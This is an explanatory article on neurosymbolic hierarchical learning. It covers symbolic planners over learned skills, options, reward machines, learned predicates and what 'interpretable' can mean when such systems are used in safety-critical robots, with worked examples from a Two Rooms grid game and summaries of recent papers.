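# Neurosymbolic hierarchical learning and its interpretability for safety-critical use

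## What is a neurosymbolic hierarchical system?

A neurosymbolic hierarchical system is a computer program that controls a robot, a vehicle or a game character on two levels. On the lower level, neural networks interpret camera images and work out the detailed movements. The upper level consists of explicit symbols, in the form of named statements about the world, rules for how those statements change, and plans that follow from the rules. The system is "neurosymbolic" because it combines neural networks with symbols, and "hierarchical" because the upper level sets intermediate goals for the lower level to achieve.

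Researchers build systems this way partly because neural networks alone do badly at long tasks, where small errors accumulate and the possible combinations of steps multiply. Another reason is that people can read the upper level, but not the inside of a large network. Where a failure can injure someone, this readability matters more than performance on long tasks, but it is also harder to assess.

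### The basic terms

Part of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. The *state* is the situation at one moment, an *action* is something that changes it, and the *agent* is whatever takes the actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward, without being told which action was right. Many robots instead learn by imitation, from recordings of people doing the task. In both cases the policy is now usually a *neural network*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs improve. A single weight usually doesn't stand for anything a person could name.

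The remaining terms come from automated planning. A *predicate* is a named statement that is true or false in a given state, such as "the door is open". A predicate's *grounding* is its link to the sensor data that should make it true, and the *concept extractor* is the network that reads the data and outputs the truth values. A *skill* is a learned low-level policy with conditions for starting and stopping. An *operator* is a symbolic description of a skill that lists which predicates must hold before the skill starts and which ones the skill changes. A *plan* is a sequence of operators that leads from the present state to the goal. A *world model* predicts the next state from the present state and an action, using either learned weights (a neural world model) or rules over predicates (a symbolic one).

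### An example: Two Rooms

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game called Two Rooms that illustrates all of this. The game is played on a grid of 9 by 15 cells, surrounded by walls and divided down the middle by an inner wall. The agent starts in one room, and the goal is in the other. The only way through is a single door cell, which starts closed, opens one time step after the agent stands on a button, and then stays open. At each step the agent tries to move one cell north, east, south or west, and stays put if a wall or the closed door is in the way. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, steps on one of the six lava cells, or has used forty actions.

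The system receives a colour image of the grid. Its symbolic state records whether each cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall, lava, the button or the closed door. With six concepts and 135 cells, the state consists of 810 yes-or-no statements. From these, Andreoni and colleagues define a few more predicates, such as `at_goal` and `on_lava`, and they write the dynamics as rules. One rule, which anyone can check against the game, is that a cell holds the closed door at the next step if it holds the door now and the agent is not standing on the button.

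The paper's planner works directly with single grid moves. A hierarchical system would add larger units above those moves. The three operators below are examples of what these units might look like and do not come from the paper.

| Operator | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| `press_button` | `in_start_room`, `door_closed` | `door_open` | `door_closed` |
| `cross_door` | `in_start_room`, `door_open` | `in_goal_room` | `in_start_room` |
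| `walk_to_goal` | `in_goal_room` | `at_goal` | (nothing) |

A planner can work backwards from the goal. Only `walk_to_goal` makes `at_goal` true, and it needs `in_goal_room`. Only `cross_door` makes `in_goal_room` true, and it needs an open door, which only `press_button` provides. The agent starts in the first room with the door closed, so the plan is `press_button`, `cross_door`, `walk_to_goal`. The table does not need an entry stating that pressing the button leaves the agent in the same room, because it follows a convention from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) that anything not listed among an operator's effects stays as it was.

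Lava is missing from the table altogether, and the plan would look the same if lava covered half the floor. The prohibition has to come from somewhere else, and the usual place is a *specification*, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Designers often write specifications in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. The version that Andreoni and colleagues use applies to sequences of finite length and adds a handful of operators to ordinary logic:

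- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- F φ: φ holds at some step, now or later ("eventually").
- G φ: φ holds at every step from now on ("globally", or "always").
- φ U ψ: ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step until then.

"Never enter lava" becomes G ¬`on_lava`, where ¬ means "not". The whole task is F `at_goal` ∧ G ¬`on_lava`, which means "reach the goal at some point and never stand on lava". In the game, the second half is redundant because lava ends the episode, so, as Andreoni and colleagues note, any plan that reaches the goal is automatically safe. In a factory, however, a robot arm can strike somebody and then finish the job, so its designers have to state the prohibition separately from the goal.

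When a network supplies the truth values, the concept extractor outputs a degree between 0 and 1, so temporal logic needs a rule for combining degrees. Andreoni and colleagues use two rules. One calculates the degree of "always" by multiplying the degrees of all the steps, and the other takes the smallest. Suppose "not on lava" has a degree of 0.99 at each of forty steps. Multiplication gives about 0.67 for "never on lava", and the minimum gives 0.99. Neither number is a measured probability that the agent stays off the lava, although a reader could easily mistake it for one.

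### One decision, from image to motor command

Suppose the agent in a hierarchical version of Two Rooms is three cells west of the button and the door is closed. A single decision would pass through these steps.

| Step | What happens | Neural or symbolic | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | A colour picture of the grid arrives | Raw data | The picture |
| Concept extractor | `door_closed` gets 0.97, `in_start_room` 0.99 | Neural | The names and numbers, without the reasons for them |
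| Threshold | Values above 0.5 count as true | Symbolic | Everything |
| Planner | `press_button`, `cross_door`, `walk_to_goal` | Symbolic | The plan and the operators behind it |
| Subgoal | Reach a state in which `door_open` holds | Symbolic | Everything |
| Skill | A network turns image and subgoal into a move | Neural | Only the output |
| Motor command | One cell east | Output | The command |

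The readable steps sit between two neural networks, one that extracts concepts and one that carries out skills. If the concept extractor gives `door_open` a value of 0.6 while the door is in fact closed, the planner leaves out `press_button` and sends the agent into the closed door. The plan fails even though each line follows correctly from the one before. The skill for `press_button` may also take any route to the button, and before the agent moves, the symbolic record doesn't show whether that route runs beside the lava or over it.

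*Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system with almost the same structure. One of its test tasks, PushBarrier, also has a button, which a simulated robot must press to open a barrier before it can push two blocks to their places on the far side. The planner is an ordinary one that reads PDDL, the standard notation for planning problems since the late 1990s. Each skill has its own trained network, which takes the current observation *o* and jointly generates a short sequence of movements *x* and a sequence of confidences *z* that each predicate will hold at each coming step. The network learns the joint distribution p(*x*, *z* | *o*). The robot carries out the first movement or two, and the program counts confidences above a threshold such as 0.5 as true. This cycle repeats until the skill's listed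 effects appear or a stopping condition applies, and then the planner plans again.

For inspection, it matters that the planner's state is a forecast, which the network makes before the next camera image arrives. Each new image corrects only the following forecast. Quartey and colleagues have a good reason for generating movements and predicates together, since two separate models can contradict each other. But the same network then both moves the robot and produces the report of whether the movement worked, so an inspector who reads "barrier open" has no independent evidence that the barrier is open.

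*NS-VLA* (2026) handles the same step differently. It starts from a vision-language-action model, a network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The system counts a step as complete only when both the network and a fixed formula over the robot's own body readings and commands indicate that it is. The formula does not use the images, so a fault in the vision network cannot corrupt it. Presumably the formula can confirm that the gripper has closed, but not that it has closed on the right cup.

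### From Shakey to the present

The upper level is much older than the lower one. From 1966 to 1972 the Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a mobile robot with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. Its sponsors included the US agency now called DARPA, which has since funded a neurosymbolic programme. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints project reports that describe five levels. The vehicle was at the bottom. Above it came simple commands such as "roll" and "tilt", then preprogrammed routines such as "push" and "go to", then the planner STRIPS, and at the top a program that carried out the plan and monitored it. The robot's world model was a list of logical statements, such as `doorstatus(d1 "open")`.

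STRIPS introduced the form of operator used in the table above. Nilsson and Fikes define an operator by its name, a precondition, a list of statements to add and a list to delete. They also distinguish a *routine*, which makes the robot move, from an *operator*, which only describes the routine for planning. This distinction is easy to lose in later work, but it means that a plan is only as good as its operator descriptions, which can be wrong. In their retrospective on STRIPS, Fikes and Nilsson recall that planning research was for many years frequently based on the representation they had developed for it.

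Shakey's builders wrote every level by hand, so in principle a person could read all of it. This required a very simple environment. The objects were boxes and wedges painted red, grey or white, on a floor without markings, under lighting that almost eliminated shadows. The team had decided at the outset not to do extensive research on vision, and one of the reports in Nilsson's collection describes the first step towards general machine vision as "very small indeed". Even in this system, a readable label could mislead. The software treated a movement as "settled" once it had stopped, even if the robot had bumped into an obstacle halfway, so the documentation warned users that settling did not mean success.

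During the 1990s, reinforcement learning researchers also came to use hierarchies, but they started from trial-and-error learning. A policy that picks one small movement at a time needs a very long time to find a distant reward by chance. Hierarchical reinforcement learning shortens this search by letting the agent choose among larger units of behavior. The best-known unit is the *option*, which consists of a set of states where it may start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. Planning researchers would call an option a skill. The upper level that chose among options was typically a learned policy too, so these systems mostly lacked an upper level that a person could read.

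Current hybrids keep the learned skills and put a planner or an explicit procedure back above them. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines a vision-language-action model with a task graph, which records which steps depend on which and where the procedure branches. Its two domains are clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model explores a scene and writes down the initial state. A search program then plans under fixed PDDL rules, so the model no longer has to guess which actions are possible at each step. *STRIPS-WM* (2026), whose title includes the phrase "STRIPS-style world models from images", appeared more than fifty years after the original STRIPS. The symbolic planning format has changed little in that time,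 but neural networks now handle perception and movement, and some systems also learn the symbols. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) notes, however, that earlier methods typically need people to define the predicates in advance.

### What "interpretable" can mean

The case for using these systems in dangerous settings rests on the claim that a readable high level makes a learned system easier to inspect, correct and certify. Andreoni and colleagues similarly call purely neural world models "difficult to inspect, adapt, and safely plan in". In Two Rooms, an inspector could look up whether the system classifies a certain cell as lava. If somebody changed the door mechanism, an engineer could rewrite the door rule without changing the network. An assessor could try to prove that no plan the rules allow crosses lava. For these methods to work, however, the lava predicate has to match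 actual lava, the lower level has to behave as the rewritten rule describes, and the proof has to hold for the machine as well as for the rules.

The claim is also hard to assess because "interpretable" can refer to at least three different properties.

A system can be called interpretable because it has *readable parts*, meaning predicates with meaningful names and rules that a person can follow. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) claims interpretability in this sense. It expresses a robot's safety requirements as logical rules over learned predicates and presents them as a transparent alternative to numerical costs. The rules are easier to read than a cost function, but reading them cannot show whether the predicates are correct. A symbolic format also doesn't guarantee readability. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with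 Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) points to an earlier system, IVNTR, that invents its own predicates. IVNTR's developers acknowledge that the physical meaning of those predicates is hard to interpret because they are neural networks. A large number of rules can also be hard to read. Andreoni and colleagues give their system sixteen constraints for the full version of Two Rooms, a toy problem. Each constraint is short enough to understand at a glance, but eight of them apply to every cell and direction, and those eight come to roughly four thousand statements when written out in full.

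Another property is *traceable decisions*, which means that a person can later follow the steps that led to a particular action. *NS-VLA* claims to provide a high-level trace that people can read and verify at every decision. For Two Rooms, the trace might record that `door_closed` was true, that the plan began with `press_button`, and that the agent then moved east. Such a log would be useful after an accident, but it would start from the concept extractor's output and end where the skill begins. It could therefore record that the system treated the door as open without recording why.

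The most demanding property is that people can correctly predict the system's behaviour. An evaluator can test this by showing somebody the rules and the current state, asking what the system will do next, and comparing the answer with what it does. Readable parts do not guarantee correct predictions. A person who knows the three operators can predict that the agent will open the door, but not which cells it will cross on the way. Reading them is not strictly necessary either, since most people can predict a lift quite well without having seen its control program. An engineer repairing a faulty rule can manage with readable parts, and an accident investigator mostly needs the trace. Somebody who works next to the robot has to predict what it will do in the next few seconds, and an assessor who certifies it has to make such predictions for situations that have not yet occurred.

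## How do the symbolic and neural levels divide the work?

The symbolic and neural levels are connected through skills. A skill such as "open the door" is a single step with a known result in the symbolic plan, but the neural network may need dozens of movements to produce that result. Neurosymbolic designs differ mainly in what chooses the next skill and in what happens when a skill doesn't produce the result assumed in the plan.

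### The formal definition of a skill

The formal definition comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), the paper that introduced options. A skill is a triple ⟨*I*, π, β⟩:

- *I*, the start set, contains the states in which the skill may begin.
- π, the policy, gives the probability of each action in each state while the skill runs.
- β, the stopping condition, gives the probability, for each state, that the skill ends there.

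Sutton and colleagues suggest that an open-the-door skill could have a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, a stopping condition that recognises an open door, and a start set that includes only states with a door in them. The policy is easier to build because it has to work only where the skill can start or continue. A policy for docking with a battery charger need not cover positions from which the charger is out of sight. But if the upper level starts the skill from one of those positions, the robot still follows the network's output, even though the policy may not work there.

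A stopping condition that depends only on the current state cannot express a time limit. Sutton and colleagues therefore also let the policy π and the stopping condition β depend on everything that has happened since the skill began. Robots need this because an arm pushing at a jammed door has to stop at some point.

If the upper level learns by trial and error, it needs an estimate of how much reward will follow from starting skill *o* in state *s*, written Q(*s*, *o*). Suppose the skill ends after *k* steps in state *s*′. The update is then

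Q(*s*, *o*) ← Q(*s*, *o*) + α [ *r* + γᵏ max Q(*s*′, *o*′) − Q(*s*, *o*) ]

where the maximum is over the skills *o*′ available in *s*′. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and *r* is the discounted reward that the agent collected while the skill ran. With *k* = 1 this is the ordinary update for single actions.

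Suppose the agent in Two Rooms stands three cells west of the button. The door opens one step after the agent reaches the button, so `press_button` lasts four steps. With no reward on the way, γ = 0.9 and a best estimate of 0.8 afterwards, the target is 0.9⁴ × 0.8, or about 0.52. With α = 0.5, the update raises an old estimate of 0.2 to about 0.36. If the agent had wandered and taken ten steps, the target would have been only about 0.28, so the update favours quick skills without a separate penalty for slow ones.

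Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, where each move goes in the intended direction two times out of three. They supplied eight skills, each leading from a room to one of its hallways. When the goal was a hallway, their planning procedure found an optimal policy after two passes over the grid, because correct values spread a whole room per pass instead of the one cell per pass possible with single moves. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with the hallway skills alone could never fully solve the task, because none of them ends there. With single moves added, the planner found good values everywhere within four passes. An upper level can only plan to reach places where its skills end, so a poor choice of skills limits it however well it plans.

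### Three ways to join the levels

| Design | What chooses the next skill | What people usually supply | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with subgoals | A search over operators | Predicates and operators | The symbolic state, the operators and the plan |
| Reward machine | A learned policy | Named events and the stages of the task | The current stage and the conditions for leaving it |
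| Neural hierarchy | A neural network | A reward | Subgoals, often without names |

The *planner with subgoals* is the arrangement in the door example above. Its main practical advantage is that engineers can train skills separately and recombine them. In *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Planning for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Zhang, Dean and Ramirez-Amaro (2026) gave a robot arm six operators (reach, lift, move, stack, insert and push), each with its own learned policy. The upper level checks the operators' preconditions against the current state and selects an operator as the task unfolds, without an external planner, so it can react when somebody moves an object. They report success rates of around 95% for chains of skills and 84% for a new task, opening a door, although they describe the sample for the new task as small.

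A *reward machine* tracks progress through a task without modelling how actions change the world. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a tuple ⟨*U*, *u*₀, *F*, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where *U* is a finite set of stages, *u*₀ is the initial stage, and *F* contains the stages that end the task. At each step, a labelling function identifies which named events have just occurred. δᵤ maps the current stage and those events to the next stage, and δᵣ gives the reward function for the current stage.

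Their example is a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. In stage *u*₀, the robot has no coffee, and reaching the office earns nothing. When it reaches a coffee machine, the task moves to stage *u*₁, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task without reward in either stage. The learned policy receives both the detailed state and the stage, so the robot can behave differently in the same corridor depending on whether it has coffee.

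This structure also makes learning faster. If the robot wanders into the office before it has found any coffee, an ordinary learner learns only that this brings no reward. With a reward machine, the program can also calculate the reward that the same movement would have brought in stage *u*₁, so the policy already improves at finding the office. This calculation is valid because the stage does not affect how the robot moves. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra experiences still converges to an optimal policy, provided the values are stored in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

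A hierarchical version has one skill for each transition between stages and a learned policy that selects among them. It can learn faster, but may settle on a worse solution. The skill for getting coffee receives its bonus at any coffee machine, so it learns to go to the nearest one, even if another machine would make the whole trip shorter. A planner with subgoals has the same problem whenever a subgoal such as "has coffee" leaves out something that affects the next step.

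How much a reward machine helps depends on how designers use it. Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, report that their reward-machine baseline never earned any reward in a game with four keys. They used the machine to add bonuses and penalties to the reward and do not describe using the extra experiences that Toro Icarte and colleagues recommend, so the result is only weak evidence against reward machines in general.

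In the better of Murari and colleagues' two methods for that game, logical rules recommend actions, and the program raises the probability of those actions during training. At full strength it doubles their weight, so one recommended action among four equally likely ones goes from 25% to 40%. The boost then shrinks to zero. The method works well for exploration. On the largest grid with four keys, it was the only one to come close to the best possible result. But the finished agent runs on its network alone, so someone who reads the rules learns how they guided training but cannot assume that they still determine what the agent does.

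A *neural hierarchy* has levels but no readable symbols. In feudal reinforcement learning, which dates from 1992, a "manager" policy sets tasks for a "worker" policy. In goal-conditioned methods, the upper network outputs a subgoal, which the lower network takes as an additional input. The subgoal may be a position, which an engineer can plot on a map. It may also be a list of numbers in a space that the networks have learned, as in a system described by Zhang and colleagues, where the lower level builds this space through self-play. These methods are attractive because nobody has to define predicates, but even an engineer who logs every subgoal has no rule to inspect or correct. In *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer*, Baheri and Alm (2025) object that such hierarchies lack explicit logical constraints and interpretability.

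### The gap between the plan and the skill

In a symbolic upper level, an operator can describe its skill inaccurately. The planner assumes the skill produces the operator's effects from every state in which the preconditions hold. In Two Rooms, the preconditions of `cross_door` hold in every cell of the start room once the door is open. If the network for this skill has trained only in rooms without lava, the agent may reach the door from some of those cells and walk into lava from others, and the planner cannot tell these cells apart.

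Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, call this the semantic gap. Their example is a movement policy trained in an empty maze and then used in a maze with walls. They write that a plan may prove infeasible because of such incomplete knowledge, chance effects or wrongly detected obstacles.

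Sutton and colleagues had already pointed out that if a planner has correct models of its skills for every detailed state, the agent is certain to achieve on average, over many attempts, the value the planner calculated. They contrasted this with planning methods that merge detailed states, which generally offer no such guarantee even when their models are correct. Symbolic planners are among these methods because they merge states by design.

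One way to narrow the gap is to learn the operators from what the skills actually do. Another is to let the upper level start with a crude model and correct it whenever a skill fails.

### Correcting the map after a failure

Panda and colleagues take the second approach, which they call incremental knowledge. The upper level keeps a map of discrete cells, and the lower level is a neural policy that can move towards any nearby target. The system repeats the following steps:

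1. A planner called D\* finds the shortest route to the goal on the current map. It treats unexplored cells as free.
2. The first intermediate point on the route becomes the subgoal.
3. The neural policy moves towards the subgoal while a monitor watches for collisions.
4. If the policy reaches the subgoal, the agent's position on the map changes. If it runs into something, the program enters an obstacle in the map.
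5. D\* plans again from wherever the agent now is.

Suppose a wall with one gap lies between the agent and the goal. The agent heads straight for the goal, hits the wall, and the map gains one blocked cell. The next route goes around that cell, so the agent hits the wall one cell further along, and this continues until it finds the gap. The map is still mostly blank, but it contains what the agent needed for this trip.

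The comparison system, RGL, first explores to build a graph of the whole environment, whatever the goal is, and then searches that graph for routes. Panda and colleagues tested both systems in three simulated mazes with noisy movement, using five versions of the movement policy and ten start-goal pairs for each. The table gives the average number of movement steps.

| | Four Rooms | Medium Maze | Hard Maze |
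|---|---|---|---|
| First goal, RGL | 2,080 | 10,412 | 17,456 |
| First goal, incremental | 65 | 148 | 209 |
| Preparation, RGL (full training) | 100,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Preparation, incremental (75 goals) | 2,936 | 3,095 | 4,651 |
| One goal after preparation, RGL | 40 | 48 | 70 |
| One goal after preparation, incremental | 31 | 40 | 58 |

For the first goal, the incremental system needs between 32 and 84 times fewer steps. This overstates its advantage somewhat, since RGL's exploration isn't designed to reach a goal quickly. The preparation figures give a better comparison, and they show the incremental system doing at least as well after a few thousand steps as RGL does after hundreds of thousands. Its lead on individual goals after preparation is much less certain, because the results vary widely between runs. Both systems also start with the same pretrained movement policy, and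 the table leaves out the steps used to train it, so the reduction in steps applies only to learning the map.

In a harder test, a simulated four-legged "ant" with a 29-dimensional state had to get through a U-shaped corridor. The incremental system reached the goal in about 1,500 steps, while building the full graph took about 10,000.

All of these tests are navigation tasks, which suit the method. A wall that stops the agent once will stop it again, so a single failure is a good reason to change the map. But a robot may drop a cup by chance, so permanently deleting "pick up cup" from its model after one failure would be a mistake. Panda and colleagues leave manipulation to future work.

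The map records what one policy managed to do, so a blocked cell may reflect a weakness of that policy, and engineers who retrain the network may have to rebuild the map. A more basic problem in dangerous settings is that the system discovers obstacles by colliding with them. In a simulated maze, a collision wastes a few steps, but elsewhere it could injure a person.

### Planning over possible worlds

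D\* optimistically assumes that every unexplored cell is free. Whether this helps depends on how likely the assumption is to be true. Suppose a long route to the goal always takes 10 steps, and a short route takes 4 if it is open. If the short route is blocked, the agent discovers this after 3 steps, goes back and takes the long route, for a total of 16 steps.

If the short route is open in three of four equally likely worlds, trying it takes (3 × 4 + 1 × 16) / 4 = 7 steps on average, fewer than the long route's 10. If it is open in only one of the four, the average is (1 × 4 + 3 × 16) / 4 = 13, and the agent should take the long route straight away. The two choices take the same number of steps on average when the short route is open in half of the worlds. D\* tries the short route in every case.

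Panda and colleagues turn this calculation into a general method, Belief World Tree Search. The program keeps a list of all the worlds consistent with what the agent has encountered so far. Each attempted move divides the list into worlds where the way is free and worlds where a wall blocks it. The total for a move is its own cost plus the average remaining cost over both groups, weighted by the number of worlds in each. At each decision the program picks the move with the lowest total. They prove that working backwards in this way through every possible sequence of moves and discoveries gives the lowest possible average cost.

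The full calculation soon becomes too large. With 128 worlds and eight possible moves, the tree has more than 100 million nodes, so the search expands only the promising branches. To judge a new branch, it simulates ten simple strategies, such as heading for the goal and following any wall to the left, in every remaining world. It then uses the best strategy's average result as the branch's value. Given enough time, the search converges to the optimal policy.

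The benefit comes from facts that link different parts of the map. If the map is known to have exactly one horizontal wall, finding a piece of it in one row rules out all the other rows. BAMCP, an earlier method that also plans with prior knowledge, treats the cells as independent, so it cannot draw this conclusion. On 80 small grids with one horizontal wall and one gap, the new search needed 21.2 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for D\* and 28.4 for BAMCP. When the wall could be horizontal or vertical, D\* needed only 2.2% more steps than the new search. The new search took about 14 minutes to compute its answers for all the grids, while D\* took less than a tenth of a second.

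In the simulated mazes, prior knowledge cut the average from 88 steps to 46. However, the list of possible worlds consisted of the three test mazes, so the agent only had to find out which one it was in. Without this information, the two planners performed almost identically. The proof of optimality also assumes that the real world is on the list, so the guarantee no longer holds if the designer leaves out the actual layout. Minimising an average also suits some quantities better than others. In the favourable example above, the quantity is still 16 in one world out of four, which is acceptable if it measures time but may not be if it represents an injury.

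### How errors at the two levels add up

Baheri and Alm analyze how much each level of their Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer contributes to the total error. Its planner searches for a sequence of operators, and a fixed function translates each operator into a subgoal. The lower level is a decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from a sequence containing the subgoal and recent states and actions, much as a language model predicts the next word from earlier ones. When the operator's effects hold, the system moves on to the next operator. If the lower level fails to carry out the operator, the planner makes a new plan.

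Baheri and Alm tested the system in two grid games. In the simple one, the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to the goal. The complex one has several keys, doors and items. In both games, a move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was. The closest competitor combined a symbolic planner with hand-written controllers. The results below are for a 10% chance that a move fails.

| | Success, simple | Steps, simple | Success, complex | Steps, complex |
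|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with decision transformer | 82% | 48 | 62% | 189 |
| Planner with hand-written controllers | 81% | 45 | 53% | 166 |

The difference in the simple game is well within the margin of error. In the complex game, the learned lower level succeeds more often but takes more steps when it succeeds, which doesn't fit the abstract's claim that the system is better in both success and efficiency. When moves in the complex game had a 30% chance of failing, the system still succeeded more than 56% of the time, while a decision transformer without subgoals almost never did. That gap is partly due to the training trajectories, which came from random exploration and so give a network that imitates them without subgoals little useful behaviour to copy.

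The planner also does an unusually large share of the work in these games. Its operators include moves from one grid cell to another, so the plan already specifies the route, and the network seems to have little left to do except handle moves that fail. The network would have far more to do if it were controlling a robot arm.

The error analysis concerns the difference between the value of the hierarchical policy and the best possible value. Baheri and Alm show that, under their assumptions, this difference is at most

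ε_sym / (1 − γ) + ε_exec / (1 − γ)² + ρ*B* / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_sym is how far the plan's cost exceeds that of the best symbolic plan, and ε_exec is the average extra cost when the network carries out an operator imperfectly. The probability that a skill fails outright is at most ρ, and *B* is the largest cost of such a failure. With γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies the planning error by 10 and the two execution terms by 100. Execution errors have the larger multiplier because they can occur in every skill and affect everything that follows.

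The bound is too loose to certify anything. Suppose ε_sym, ε_exec and ρ are each 0.01 and *B* is 1. The three terms are then 0.1, 1 and 1, for a total of 2.1. In the simple game, each step gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1. With γ = 0.9, all values therefore lie between −1 and 1, so any two policies differ in value by at most 2, which is less than the bound.

The derivation also treats the best symbolic plan, against which it measures the planning error, as if it were as good as the best possible behaviour. The robot that fetches coffee from the nearest machine is a counterexample. Its plan is correct and it carries out each skill as quickly as possible, yet the whole trip is longer than necessary. The formula has no term for this loss, or for a concept extractor that reports a closed door as open.

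## Where do the symbols and the symbolic world model come from?

A planner needs predicates and operators before it can plan. People can write them, or a program can derive them from the robot's skills, recorded demonstrations or images. The source largely determines how readable they are and which mistakes an inspector should look for.

### From pixels to relations

A camera image is a grid of numbers, none of which stands for an open door. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) point out in *From Skills to Symbols* that a robot's sensors do not detect a boundary between "open" and "closed". Somebody has to invent this abstraction and then link it to the sensor data.

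Systems often build this abstraction in stages. A perception program groups pixels into objects and describes each object by a few numbers, such as its position and angle. A predicate is a test on those numbers. For example, `DoorClosed` could hold when the door's angle is below two degrees. Some predicates are relations between objects, such as `On(block1, block2)`.

Predicates with variables for objects let one operator cover many objects. In an example from Konidaris and colleagues, the operator `OpenDoor(X)` requires `DoorUnlocked(X)` and `DoorClosed(X)`, and the planner can substitute any door for X. Without the variable, the planner would need fifty copies of the operator for a building with fifty doors.

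Each stage also discards information. `On(block1, block2)` is true both when block1 sits in the middle of block2 and when it is about to slide off. The planner has far fewer states to search as a result, but it can no longer distinguish these two situations.

### What a state abstraction must preserve

*Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis et al., 2022) defines the abstract state as the set of all predicates that are true in the detailed state. The strict condition on this abstraction, called *downward refinability*, is that whenever an operator leads from abstract state *s* to abstract state *s*′, its skill can be carried out from every detailed state matching *s* so that it ends in a detailed state matching *s*′. If all operators meet this condition, any abstract plan that reaches the goal can be carried out in full, because each skill can start from whichever detailed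 state the previous one ends in.

In Two Rooms, `cross_door` has no safe route from some cells in the start room when lava cuts them off from the door. A designer can add a predicate such as `path_to_door` to distinguish the cells that have a safe route from those that don't. Alternatively, the designer can accept that some plans will fail and check each one in detail before using it.

Silver and colleagues check the plans because learned abstractions typically lose critical geometric information. They require an operator to work from at least one matching state, not all. Their planner runs two searches, so they call the method bilevel planning. The upper search generates a sequence of operators. The lower search fills in the continuous details, such as where to grip a block, simulates each step and compares the resulting predicates with the operator's predicted effects. If it finds no details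 that work, the upper search generates another sequence.

Silver and colleagues also measured what happens when the planner may try only one sequence per task. In three of their four simulated environments, this made almost no difference. In the fourth, Tools, where a robot fastens parts with screws, nails and bolts, the success rate fell from 96.8% to 42.8%. Tools has physical constraints that the predicates cannot express. The two-level check therefore compensates for a poor abstraction, but only if the robot has an accurate simulator, which Silver and colleagues assume it has. Without one, the robot would discover that a plan was bad only by executing it.

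### Predicates that people write

In some systems, people supply all the symbols and rules. In the Concept-Grounded World Models that Andreoni and colleagues tested on Two Rooms, only the network that processes the images is trained. This approach requires an environment without chance events or hidden information, and rules that determine every next state exactly.

Hand-written symbols are easy to read because the same person chose the name and the rule. Writing them is laborious, though, and the designer must foresee what the planner will need. A designer who thinks of `holding` may not think of `hand_empty`, and the planner may then waste time on plans in which the robot lifts a second block without putting down the first.

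### Symbols derived from skills

Konidaris and colleagues start from a robot's existing skills and work out which symbols a planner needs in order to combine those skills. They define a symbol as the name of a set of detailed states, together with a test for whether a state belongs to the set. For example, `AtTable13` names the set of states in which the robot counts as being at a particular table.

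Suppose the robot is somewhere in the set of states *Z*₀ and the plan is to run skill 1 and then skill 2. It can certainly run skill 1 if every state in *Z*₀ lies in that skill's start set, *I*₁. Now let *Z*₁ contain every state in which skill 1 could end. The robot can certainly continue if all of *Z*₁ lies inside *I*₂. For a plan with *n* skills, the test is

*Z*₀ ⊆ *I*₁, *Z*₁ ⊆ *I*₂, …, *Z*ₙ₋₁ ⊆ *I*ₙ

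where ⊆ means "lies entirely inside". If even one reachable state falls outside the next start set, the robot might get stuck there. Any other correct test must therefore give the same answers as this one. It follows that symbols for where each skill can start, plus a way to compute symbols for where it can end, are both sufficient and necessary for deciding whether a plan is feasible. The same researchers had already announced this result in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (2014).

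Computing the end states can be arbitrarily hard, because a skill might send every start state to a different, unrelated end state. Many robot skills are simpler. A skill that drives the robot to a charging station ends in roughly the same place wherever it began, so a single end set describes it. A program can then draw an arrow from one skill to another whenever the first skill's end set lies inside the second skill's start set. With 20 skills, this takes 400 comparisons. Planning then becomes a search for a path along the arrows, which no longer requires sensor data.

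In Two Rooms, `press_button` ends with the agent on the button and the door open. If `cross_door` can start anywhere in the start room while the door is open, there is an arrow from `press_button` to `cross_door`. Suppose another skill, `go_to_middle`, ends in one of five cells, and `cross_door` works from only four of them. The two sets overlap, but there is no arrow, because a plan that runs `go_to_middle` and then `cross_door` could fail. Konidaris and colleagues also give a probabilistic version, which replaces sets of states with probability distributions. If the five cells were equally likely, this version would give the plan an 80% chance of working.

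Other skills need more preparation. "Walk through the door you are facing" ends in different rooms depending on where the robot stands, so the method splits it into one skill per door. Opening a cupboard changes nothing else in the kitchen, so the method also records which variables each skill changes. The program can then generate ordinary PDDL operators from the start sets, end sets and lists of changed variables. In the worst case, the number of operators grows exponentially.

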